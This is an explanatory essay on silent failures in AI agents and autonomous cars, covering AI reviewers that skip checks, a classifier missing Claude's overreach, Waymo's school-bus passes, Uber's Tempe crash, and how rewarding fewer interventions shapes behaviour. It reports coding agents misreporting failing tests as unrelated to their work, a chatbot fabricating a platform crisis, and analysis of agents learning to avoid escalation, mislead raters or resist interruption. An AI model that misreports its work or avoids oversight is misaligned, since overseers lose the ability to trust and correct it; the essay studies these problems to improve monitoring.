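Anthropic's classifier performed as well late in a session as early on, which suggests that an AI reviewer can avoid fatigue. But it can still miss errors by not looking for them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a Claude model review one-page financial briefs drafted by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time and could check all nine figures with nine lookups.

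Lijo fixed the number of lookups the reviewer made. It caught no errors when it made no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. There were only 25 faulty briefs at each level, so the middle two figures are rough, but the same model could have almost any catch rate, depending on how much checking it did.

In another test, the reviewer decided how much to check. Its instructions counted a lookup as three minutes of work and a missed error as ten hours. A full check would therefore take 27 minutes and be worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When Lijo stated the true error rate, the reviewer's choices largely matched this calculation. It usually checked nothing at a 2% error rate and always checked every line at 10% or more.

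Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true rate in the set of 40 was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups for 29 of the drafts and missed nine of the 12 errors. When given the true rate, it caught all 12. The false belief about the drafter's reliability lowered the catch rate, much as complacency might in a person. Warning the reviewer that the 3% figure was unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

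Unlike the human programmers, the reviewer corrected the error all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed one. All its failures came from skipping lookups. A company could fix that by requiring all nine lookups every time, which would be much harder to enforce with a tired employee.

However, few jobs come with such a complete checklist. Nine lookups covered everything that could be wrong with a brief, but no fixed number of tests can do that for a large program. Lijo also tested only one reviewer model, with planted errors and explicit costs. The AI that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts, so the experiment could not measure how well the reviewer would catch natural ones.

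In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also had selective labels, because it included only actions that an employee had refused or that had been flagged afterwards. The classifier may be worse at catching failures that nobody noticed.

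Agents that check their own work are similarly worse at noticing failures with no obvious sign. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested whether agents noticed when a software tool returned a bad result. The agents flagged about 91% of obvious faults, such as timeouts, but only about 59% of quiet ones. They also flagged a problem in 27% of cases where the tool had worked. If 5% of results were quietly wrong and the rest were sound, only about one in ten flagged results would actually be wrong.

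Coding agents did much worse over a series of related tasks. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop software in stages, they failed to notice their earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed the error in only 50 stages, and repaired it in 34 of those. In 367 stages, the agent finished with its own tests still failing, and in 321 of them it said the failure was unrelated to its work or existed before its changes.

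## Which failures stay silent, and who finds them in the end?

A failure that gets past the agent, its checks and its user can still come to light later, often because somebody reads the output closely or an outsider records it on camera. Until then, it may stay silent because the output looks plausible, the checks don't cover the fault, or a piece of software discards the error message. The harm may also fall on someone with no connection to the system, or appear only weeks later.

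### An error page becomes news

The false "Hugging Face platform crisis" that Wu's personal assistant reported began with one malformed character. A nightly job was looking for themes in about 290 notes when the character cut short a request to a language model, and the receiving software rejected the request with an error code. The job's logging function then wrote the error messages to the same output stream that the next step read as results. A second language model call, meant to find connections across the day's notes, turned those messages into the story.

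Every component did what its programmers intended, and a monitor that checked whether the digest was sent would have detected no failure. The most important repair was a single operator that sent the log messages to a separate stream. Wu also instructed the models not to invent facts, but treats such instructions as a last resort, secondary to keeping error text out of the material.

The same assistant produced other fabrications. In one case, the software saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the owner asked an unrelated question, and the model answered with instructions for giving a background process access to the whole disk. The owner might well have followed them, because people readily accept work that looks finished.

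### Tests that never try the attack

A test suite can only catch failures on the inputs it includes. In one task from *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, agents had to repair code that built a system command from a user's input, which would let an attacker run their own commands. One agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

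That was one of the 170 silent failures confirmed among 1,030 runs. In 82 of them (48%) the agent left out a protection the task needed. In 52 (31%) it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 (21%) it attempted a defence an attacker could get around.

Some of the seven agent frameworks in the study used several agents with separate roles, including an AI reviewer. In at least 87 of the 170 cases, a reviewer received the work but did not stop the weakness. For example, a planning agent forgot to restrict which folders a program could read, a coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking that the functions worked. This count doesn't show what share of weaknesses reviewers caught, because code that a reviewer had corrected would not be among the 170.

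The count of 170 also leaves out weaknesses that the search could not find. A security scanner and a scoring rule flagged 252 results, and a researcher examined only those. When a second researcher independently judged 35 of them, the two agreed on 28, so some of the confirmed cases are debatable. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the frequency is a poor guide to current agents.

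Server monitoring can have the same gap. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a fault that occurred when two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each process read the history, added a turn and saved it, and the second save erased the turn from the first. Every request still reported success. They noticed the fault only because a benchmark showed the model drifting from its assigned persona when the system was busy.

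*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates failures that an available check would have caught, had anyone installed it, from failures that no signal in the system could reveal. The security weaknesses mostly belong to the first group, since a scanner found them. But somebody has to think of the check, and in 12 of the 15 incidents Wu reviewed, nobody had thought to check the aspect that went wrong. Wu found that the assistant's audit could not have fully prevented any of the 15, though checks added afterwards would help stop 13 of them from recurring.

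### Errors that get lost on the way

Sometimes an error message exists but never reaches anyone in a usable form. Wu's assistant failed to produce its evening digest two days in a row, and the owner received only a "Bad Gateway" alert. The digest failed because daytime jobs had used up the backup provider's free quota. The provider had reported this, but three pieces of software each dropped part of the error as they passed it along. In another case, the daily audit counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, so it reported that every rule held.

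Errors can also go unnoticed when an online database ignores part of a request it doesn't recognize. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs, which programs use to query databases of genes, species or scientific papers. They sent each one requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly misnamed filter. Eleven returned a normal-looking result for at least one mistake. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large.

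Suppose a database holds 300 human tissue samples, 40 of them from the liver. An agent asks for human liver samples but misnames the liver filter, and the API returns all 300. Nothing in that response shows the mistake. Querying the non-liver samples and all human samples can reveal it, because the liver and non-liver counts must add up to the total. If the API returns 300 for liver and 260 for everything else, they add up to 560 instead of 300, so at least one count is wrong.

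Dip and colleagues then tested how agents handle such evidence. They built a catalogue of 400 records, inserted faults that made it return wrong counts, and gave counting questions to seven open-weight models. The table shows how often the agents gave a wrong number when a fault was present.

| What the agent received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The faulty count alone | 74.0% |
| Permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% |
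| A warning that the count had failed a check | 70.1% |
| The warning and the permission | 18.2% |
| No count, because the software withheld it | 1.7% |

The warning alone hardly changed the agents' answers, although they noticed it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on sound results to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning but gave the number anyway. When the agents were also allowed to say that the count could not be determined, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. Permission without the warning did not help, because the agents had no reason to doubt the count.

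The 18.2% is an average over models that ranged from 0% to 59%. Three newer commercial models also varied widely. With both the warning and the permission, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 2.3% of faulty runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 45.1%. Withholding the count worked much more consistently.

Even with the warning and the permission, the open-weight models were correct in only 5% of faulty runs, and in 77% they said they could not determine the count. That is still a large improvement for a person relying on the agent, because such an admission can prompt them to look for the fault, while a wrong number usually won't. Dip and colleagues inserted these faults on purpose, so the percentages don't show how often agents get wrong counts from the 15 real APIs in ordinary use.

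### When somebody else pays, or pays later

When an agent writes code that passes its tests, the programmer has a working product and no reason to object. A year later, that code may leak the data of customers who never saw the agent at work.

A failure can also harm the user, who may find out too late. Bajaj recalls the Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, though no such policy existed. The mistake could surface only when he claimed the money. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

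### Found by reading

Wu's study gives the most detailed record of how such failures end. It covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the assistant was failing while every automatic indicator stayed green. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

A person found about 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant had sent or noticing that something hadn't arrived. For example, one digest looked shallow, and one day's analysis never came. Unit tests found almost none because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a fault that the tests caught never became a silent failure. The 70% therefore means that people found most of the known faults that got past the tests, not that reading finds more faults than testing does.

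The owner eventually set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no programming allowed. Wu reports that these sessions kept finding more than the automatic checks. A language model set up to review the previous day's output also found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had bugs too and once flagged a complete message as truncated.

How long a failure went unnoticed depended more on where the fault was than on how complicated it was. Ordinary bugs in code tended to show up at the next run. In the case that went unnoticed for 60 days, a backup failed because the computer's privacy settings blocked access to an external drive. The same settings blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the assistant's software recorded as normal.

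But Wu also describes that case as a 60-day investigation, in which the operators tested and rejected six explanations. They must have known for part of that time that something was wrong, so the failure went unnoticed for less than 60 days. Separate figures for how long it went unnoticed and how long the diagnosis took would have been more informative.

The study has other serious limits. It covers one system with one owner, who classified the incidents with Claude. Claude also helped build the assistant and drafted the paper, and no independent reviewer checked the classification. Wu acknowledges that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive reader. A business whose customers skim their messages would presumably find fewer of its failures this way, or find them later.

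### Found by cameras on the bus

In Austin, Texas, people who were neither users nor employees noticed a failure in Waymo's robotaxis. In August 2025 Waymo released driving software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

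The software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event Waymo later traced to it was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator learned of the Atlanta case from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

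Every school bus in Austin has cameras that record vehicles passing illegally and automatically send the footage for review, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains. By the time officials noticed a pattern in October, the cameras had recorded 12 passes by Waymo cars, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The district's lawyer wrote to the company on 29 October. Waymo's engineers had also seen a rising rate of passes that month and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to issue a fix, which it installed between 5 and 17 November.

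Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), the school district counted 19 such passes since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that its updates were in place, and in one of them a student was still in the road. Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, since installation took until 17 November. On 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on one eight days later. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

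By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One of the new cases had a different cause, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the extended stop arms.

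There was no crash. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo car did. This doesn't excuse the Waymo car's pass, but a fair comparison would require knowing how often people make the same mistake.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the fix. That doesn't prove the rate stayed the same, because the period after the fix was much longer and more people were looking. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). But schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to record the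 pass and send it to the police.

### Which intervention count would have shown it?

None of the usual counts would have shown the passes clearly.

| Count | What it would have recorded |
|---|---|
| Takeovers by a test driver | Nothing, because a driverless car has no test driver |
| Requests for remote assistance | One on 12 January; probably none when a car was sure it should go |
| Passengers asking to stop | Nothing on 12 January, because the car was empty |
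| Immobilised cars | Nothing, because the cars kept moving |

In the remote assistance row, the car correctly stopped on 12 January, asked for help and waited for the answer, but the human's answer led to a violation. A car with the autumn fault would have wrongly proceeded without asking, so it would have scored better in a count of requests for help.

Breaking down requests by subject might have helped. If Waymo had later compared each answer about a school bus with the car's own video, it could have found the wrong "No" without an outside camera. But it would have found the error by checking the answers rather than by counting requests.

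The cameras worked because they recorded every vehicle that passed a bus, whether or not anyone thought something was wrong. They had no connection to Waymo's software, so its mistake could not affect them. However, the district's count of 1.5 passes a week does not give the share of stopped buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally. That share would be 1% if the cars met 150 stopped buses a week in Austin, but 0.1% if they met 1,500. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) therefore asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

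### How long, and who noticed

The same request asked for the date of each incident, the date it was reported, and how Waymo first learned of it. Wu independently recommends that every incident report state how long the failure went unnoticed and who eventually noticed it. Many records give only the cause and the repair.

The damage from a silent failure depends largely on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose an agent handles 500 cases a day and a fault makes it get 2% of them wrong. About five cases will be wrong if somebody notices after 13 hours, and 600 if nobody notices for 60 days. In Wu's experience, finding a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it, so a company that tracks only its repair times misses most of the delay.

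Measuring how long a failure stayed silent requires the date it began and the date somebody recognised it. The date of the first recording is not enough, because Austin's cameras captured individual passes for weeks before anyone at the district saw a pattern. The starting date can also be wrong. Waymo dates its fault to the August software, but Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine passes since May 2025. Any that came before the August release must have had another cause, which stayed silent for longer.

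Knowing who noticed a failure shows which safeguards work, and which ones a company relies on without having planned to. If customers find most of an agent's failures, the company's own monitoring is weak, even if it raises few alarms. If one careful employee finds them, the company should expect failures to go unnoticed for longer when that person is on holiday. In Austin, the school district's bus cameras, installed to catch human drivers, recorded the failures. A city without cameras on its buses could have the same number of passes and no record of them.

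All these records are biased because they contain only failures that somebody eventually found. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 public AI incidents as silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The true share is probably higher, since a failure that remains silent never becomes a public incident. Wu's corpus includes only failures with a completed investigation, so it omits any that were still hidden in June 2026. The assistant had been running only since early March, so the data could not include a silence longer than about three months.

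This makes silences look shorter than they are, particularly in a new system. Suppose that every week an agent develops one fault that people find after a day and another that they find after 200 days. After 90 days, the record contains 13 faults, all found within a day. After a year, it contains about 52 faults found within a day and 24 found after 200 days, and the average silence has risen from one day to about 64. The average rises because people have begun to find the faults with long silences, even though the agent is no worse and people are no less attentive.

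## How does rewarding fewer interventions change behaviour?

Nobody intended the failures in Wu's assistant or Waymo's cars to go unnoticed. But a low intervention count can help a company attract investment, spare a supervisor awkward questions, or earn an agent a higher score in training. Each can therefore benefit from avoiding hard cases or leaving failures uncaught, as well as from failing less.

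### Easier miles, narrower reports

Self-driving companies publicized their disengagement figures when the figures were good. Waymo (2019) announced on its blog that its rate in California had halved in 2018, to one disengagement every 11,017 miles. Within about a year, the company had publicly dismissed the metric.

The law firm Fenwick (2020) argued that California's reports discouraged companies from running tests that would need many disengagements, even safe ones, because the results would make them look less ready than their rivals. Some people in the industry had accused competitors of choosing easier miles over time and presenting the result as progress. Fenwick doesn't name the accusers or give any route data, and outsiders could not check the accusation from the state's reports. Not every company avoided difficult tests. Cruise kept testing in San Francisco and Bosch kept testing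 unusual situations, although both looked worse for it.

An assessor who knows that a car has moved to easier roads can adjust for the change. Zhao and colleagues do this by adding a stated belief about how the failure rates in the old and new environments compare. Someone reading a league table usually can't adjust for it because they don't know that the car has moved.

A business with a support bot can give it easier cases too. Suppose a bot handles 500 refund requests and 500 password resets, and escalates half of the refunds and 5% of the resets. Its escalation rate is 27.5%. If the business sends all refunds straight to its staff, the rate falls to 5%, but staff now handle 525 contacts instead of 275.

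Companies can also narrow what they report. *Uber Whistleblower* (Posky, 2019) reports that Robbie Miller, a former operations manager at Uber's self-driving unit, accused companies of using "their own absurd definitions of what a disengagement is" and so erasing thousands of safety-related cases. Miller was by then working for Pronto, which had a rival approach to automated driving, and Posky wondered how much of the criticism was a sales pitch. Waymo's simulation filter is a documented example of a narrow definition, but it had some basis in the rule, so it doesn't prove that Waymo wanted to make its score look better. Vague descriptions have a similar effect. Fenwick found that Toyota Research Institute described almost all its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", from which a reader can't learn what the car did.

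In customer service, a company can lower its handoff rate by making a human harder to reach. If 300 of 1,000 customers want a person and 100 of them give up trying to reach one, the handoff rate falls from 30% to 20% although the bot has solved no additional problems. A vendor paid per resolution may also gain from this. *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, described bank customers stuck in "doom loops" with no way to reach an employee. Careless design could also produce these loops, so the report does not establish that banks created them on purpose.

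Brad Templeton (2019), in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, argued more broadly that the state was pushing companies to act unsafely to satisfy a useless metric. Templeton, a consultant who had once advised Uber's self-driving unit, thought the state should measure the safety of the testing instead of the quality of the prototypes. The best-documented case for judging his argument comes from Arizona, which had no such reports.

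### Uber in Tempe

In March 2018 Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach the company's own target of 13 miles per intervention, according to company documents described by Wakabayashi (2018), in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*. Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles in California, though its filter made the two numbers hard to compare. A year earlier, Uber's drivers do not seem to have been reluctant to intervene. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, commenting on a week of figures from March 2017 in BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, thought the drivers appeared to intervene regularly out of caution.

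The self-driving unit also had to impress a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who had considered closing it. The Arizona team wanted to take him on a ride without human intervention, according to Boing Boing (2018), citing The New York Times. In November 2017, a product document called for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration, according to internal emails seen by Business Insider. Two days later, several engineers wrote that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

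Their stated reason was that sudden manoeuvres could cause a crash if neither the operator nor other drivers reacted in time, so they thought it "better to suppress plans with emergency actions". One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Templeton argued in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (2018) that the choice is defensible if the safety drivers are good, because a car that often brakes for nothing risks being hit from behind. Templeton blamed Uber mainly for how it supervised its cars.

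Uber had weakened that supervision in September and October 2017 by cutting the operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made this simple enough for the driver to do, and that using one operator per car let it run more test cars, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). CityLab's *Self-Driving Uber Investigation Reveals Handoff Problem* (2018) links the change to Uber's ambition to accumulate miles. Former operators told CityLab about long shifts on repetitive loops, and one said that without a colleague "it was easy to get complacent with the system".

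On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

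The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the design allowed, so the car suppressed braking for one second to give the operator time to act. After that second, the permitted braking could not prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the car to brake just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during autonomous driving, to avoid interference between the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

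The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors. The finding of probable cause doesn't mention the intervention target or the planned ride. The record establishes that Uber had a target, wanted a smoother ride, suppressed hard braking and removed the second operator. It doesn't establish that the target or the ride caused the other decisions, and the move to one operator began before the November document. The operator wasn't looking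 at the road, so this wasn't a case of seeing danger and holding back to protect a score. The evidence better supports a link to Uber's wish for more testing, which left the operator alone in the car with nobody to object to the phone.

Uber later conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", Business Insider reported. Templeton's *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan* also says Uber agreed that a pure disengagement metric can reward the wrong things. Neither admission identifies a driver who acted on these incentives.

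### The supervisor's side

A takeover interrupts the test, needs an explanation and lowers the published miles per disengagement. If the safety driver does nothing, the car will often get through anyway, and nobody will ask why the driver didn't step in. Miller said that counting miles per disengagement encourages safety drivers not to disengage in unsafe situations. Miller, a former operations manager, had seen such a programme from inside, but Posky's account gives no example or number.

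Uber's formal bonus scheme graded operators on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, so it did not obviously punish takeovers. The operator in the Tempe crash had received an award for the previous quarter. Any pressure not to take over would have had to come from elsewhere, such as managers' expectations or the milestone bonuses that Uber says it gave to only a few people. After the crash, Uber's internal audit still recommended new performance measures to encourage safety and attentiveness.

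The evidence that lapses went undetected is stronger. Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule on phone use, and fired nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash, although the operator had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

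Suppose stepping in takes a supervisor two minutes of paperwork, while a missed failure takes up 100 minutes of the supervisor's time if somebody traces it. If every missed failure is traced, stepping in saves the supervisor time on average whenever the chance of failure is above 2%. If only one in ten is traced, the chance has to be above 20%. A supervisor who cares about other people's safety will step in at lower chances of failure than these, but the paperwork still discourages stepping in.

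Drivers have other reasons to intervene, since they can be hurt or prosecuted. The Tempe operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Someone who approves a coding agent's changes from a desk faces much less personal risk.

Closer monitoring makes lapses easier to trace. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Templeton warned that extreme monitoring can make employees afraid and lead them to bypass it. He suggested alerting headquarters only when a driver falls below an expected level of attention.

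### When asking doesn't pay

The same reasoning applies to an agent that training has shaped to maximise a score. Suppose each escalation costs *c* points and each detected failure costs *L* points. If the agent keeps a task, it fails with probability *p*, and somebody detects the failure with probability *d*. An undetected failure costs nothing, so the expected penalty for keeping the task is *p·d·L*. For simplicity, assume also that the human always solves an escalated task and that the agent can estimate *p* accurately. It scores better by escalating only when

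*p·d·L* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/(*d·L*).

With *c* = 1 and *L* = 10, the threshold is 10% if people catch every failure. At a catch rate of 13.6%, as in Anthropic's permission experiment, it rises to about 74%, so an agent with a 70% chance of failing still does better by keeping the task. After 50 or more prompts, the catch rate is 5% and the threshold is 200%. No probability can be that high, so the agent would never escalate, even when certain to fail.

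Suppose an agent gets 10,000 tasks. It has a 2% chance of failing on each of 9,000 easy ones, 30% on each of 800 harder ones and 80% on each of the remaining 200. The table shows what happens if training fully adapts the agent to each catch rate.

| | All failures caught | 13.6% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks escalated | 1,000 | 200 |
| Failures among tasks it keeps | 180 | 420 |
| Recorded failures | 180 | 57 |
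| Silent failures | 0 | 363 |

Weaker supervision makes both visible numbers look better. Escalations fall by 80% and recorded failures by more than two-thirds, but real failures more than double. The 240 additional failures are missed escalations, which happen on tasks the agent would have passed to a human if people had caught every failure.

Training to reduce the expected penalty can also favour failures that are hard to see. The penalty is the product of *p*, *d* and *L*, so halving the catch rate *d* reduces it as much as halving the failure rate *p*. If a confident summary lowers *d* more easily than better work lowers *p*, training will tend to reinforce the summary, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of effect in models trained on human feedback. People with limited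 time judged the models' answers to reading questions and their solutions to programming problems. After training, the answers became more convincing but no more correct, and people's rate of accepting wrong ones rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

### Silence as approval

Some methods train robots directly from human interventions. Robotics researchers developed them because watching a robot and taking over when necessary is much less work than labelling every movement. In *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), the robot learns that its situation or action was poor when an expert takes over, and that its behaviour was good enough when the expert leaves it alone. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses interventions as the reward signal, so the robot learns to avoid whatever leads a person to take over.

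This is reasonable when an expert is watching one robot closely and its mistakes are easy to see. It becomes a problem when the catch rate is low. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways. The first fails 5% of the time and always crashes when it does, so the user intervenes in 5% of cases. The second fails 20% of the time, but usually by giving a plausible wrong total, and the user notices only one failure in ten, so the user intervenes in 2% of cases. A method that penalises only interventions will favour the second fix, although it fails four times as often.

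More data of the same kind won't correct this. After 100,000 sessions, the training process would estimate more precisely what people object to, but it would still have no information about the wrong totals they accepted. The company would have to check and label some of the sessions where nobody objected, or at least treat silence as missing information instead of approval.

### Interruptions that leave no trace in the reward

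An agent might also learn to avoid being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside. Suppose sorting earns 6 points and carrying earns 10, but rain interrupts half the trips outside, which then earn nothing. Carrying averages only 5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted the rain to change its priorities.

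Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't change the behaviour it eventually learns. They prove that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming the agent will take the best available action next, even if it doesn't. An interruption therefore changes what the agent does next but not that estimate. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions affect its estimates, though a modified version avoids this.

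The proof requires that the agent keep exploring every relevant situation and that interruptions leave it enough chances to learn what would have happened without them. It also assumes that the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent is interrupted. A company that deducts points for each intervention breaks that assumption. If the robot lost 10 points for each interrupted trip, even a Q-learner would value carrying at 10 − 5 = 5 points and stay indoors. Many training methods for language models learn from sessions as they happened, which makes them more like Sarsa in this respect.

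In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied when a robot benefits from letting a person stop it. Their robot tries to do what benefits the person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which lets the person switch it off. Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth zero. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is worth 7 on average, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch available.

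That reason depends on the supervisor having good judgement. If the person stops only 13.6% of bad actions, waiting is worth about 4.4. If the person also stops 6% of good actions, waiting is worth slightly less than 4, and the robot does better by acting without asking. The reason also disappears if the robot is certain that its action is good. Most importantly, the robot's goal in the game is the person's real benefit. An agent trained to minimise recorded failures and escalations has a different goal, and it does better at that goal when the person notices less.

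### What experiments have found

Experiments with language models indirectly support the idea that training can make them ask for help less often. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with no known answer, false premises or missing information. A good response would decline to answer or point out the problem. Additional training for step-by-step reasoning made the models an average of 24% worse at this, even in mathematics and science. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

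Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built a set of mathematics problems that were unsolvable because information was missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement training could reduce models' refusal rate on these problems by more than 80%. When unsolvable problems made up 10% of the training data, models largely regained appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

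In terms of the formula, ordinary training on right answers gives zero reward for both a refusal and a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. The second result suggests that the loss comes largely from what training rewards, and that companies can repair much of it. But neither experiment penalised a model for contacting a human or varied the chance that somebody would catch its mistake. Declining a mathematics problem is also simpler than deciding, halfway through a two-hour coding task, whether to wake an engineer. A direct test would train copies of the same agent with different chances of being caught in a mistake, and count how often each failed to contact a human when it should have.

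### Handing over everything

A target can also push an agent to ask too often. If *L* were 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold at a 13.6% catch rate would fall to 0.7%, and an agent with a 2% chance of failing on even its easiest tasks would hand over every task. The resulting approval fatigue could make people less likely to catch a request that is really dangerous. Scoring rules can balance asking too often against asking too rarely better than a single large penalty can. A company will soon notice if an agent asks too often, because its employees have to answer the requests, but it may never notice if the agent asks too rarely.

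Competition, liability and reputation also give companies reasons not to hide failures. Uber stopped all testing of its self-driving cars on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing a week later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation that May. Companies can also be punished for concealment itself. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because the company had withheld information about the dragging, and federal regulators later fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports.

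Both of those failures injured or killed someone in public. When a customer believes a chatbot's wrong refund deadline, no lawsuit follows, and a competitor whose bot gives better answers gains little if customers can't tell the difference. Templeton has proposed making a robot's crash cost two or three times as much as one caused by a negligent human driver. For the agent in the formula, tripling the penalty from 10 to 30 would lower the threshold from 74% to about 25%. If supervisors caught only 5% of failures, the threshold would still be 67% with the higher penalty.

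## How can audits of unflagged cases estimate what was missed?

A company can estimate how many failures its supervisors miss by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged cases. A few hundred reviews are enough to measure common failures. Rare failures need a larger or more carefully chosen sample, and usually help from AI reviewers.
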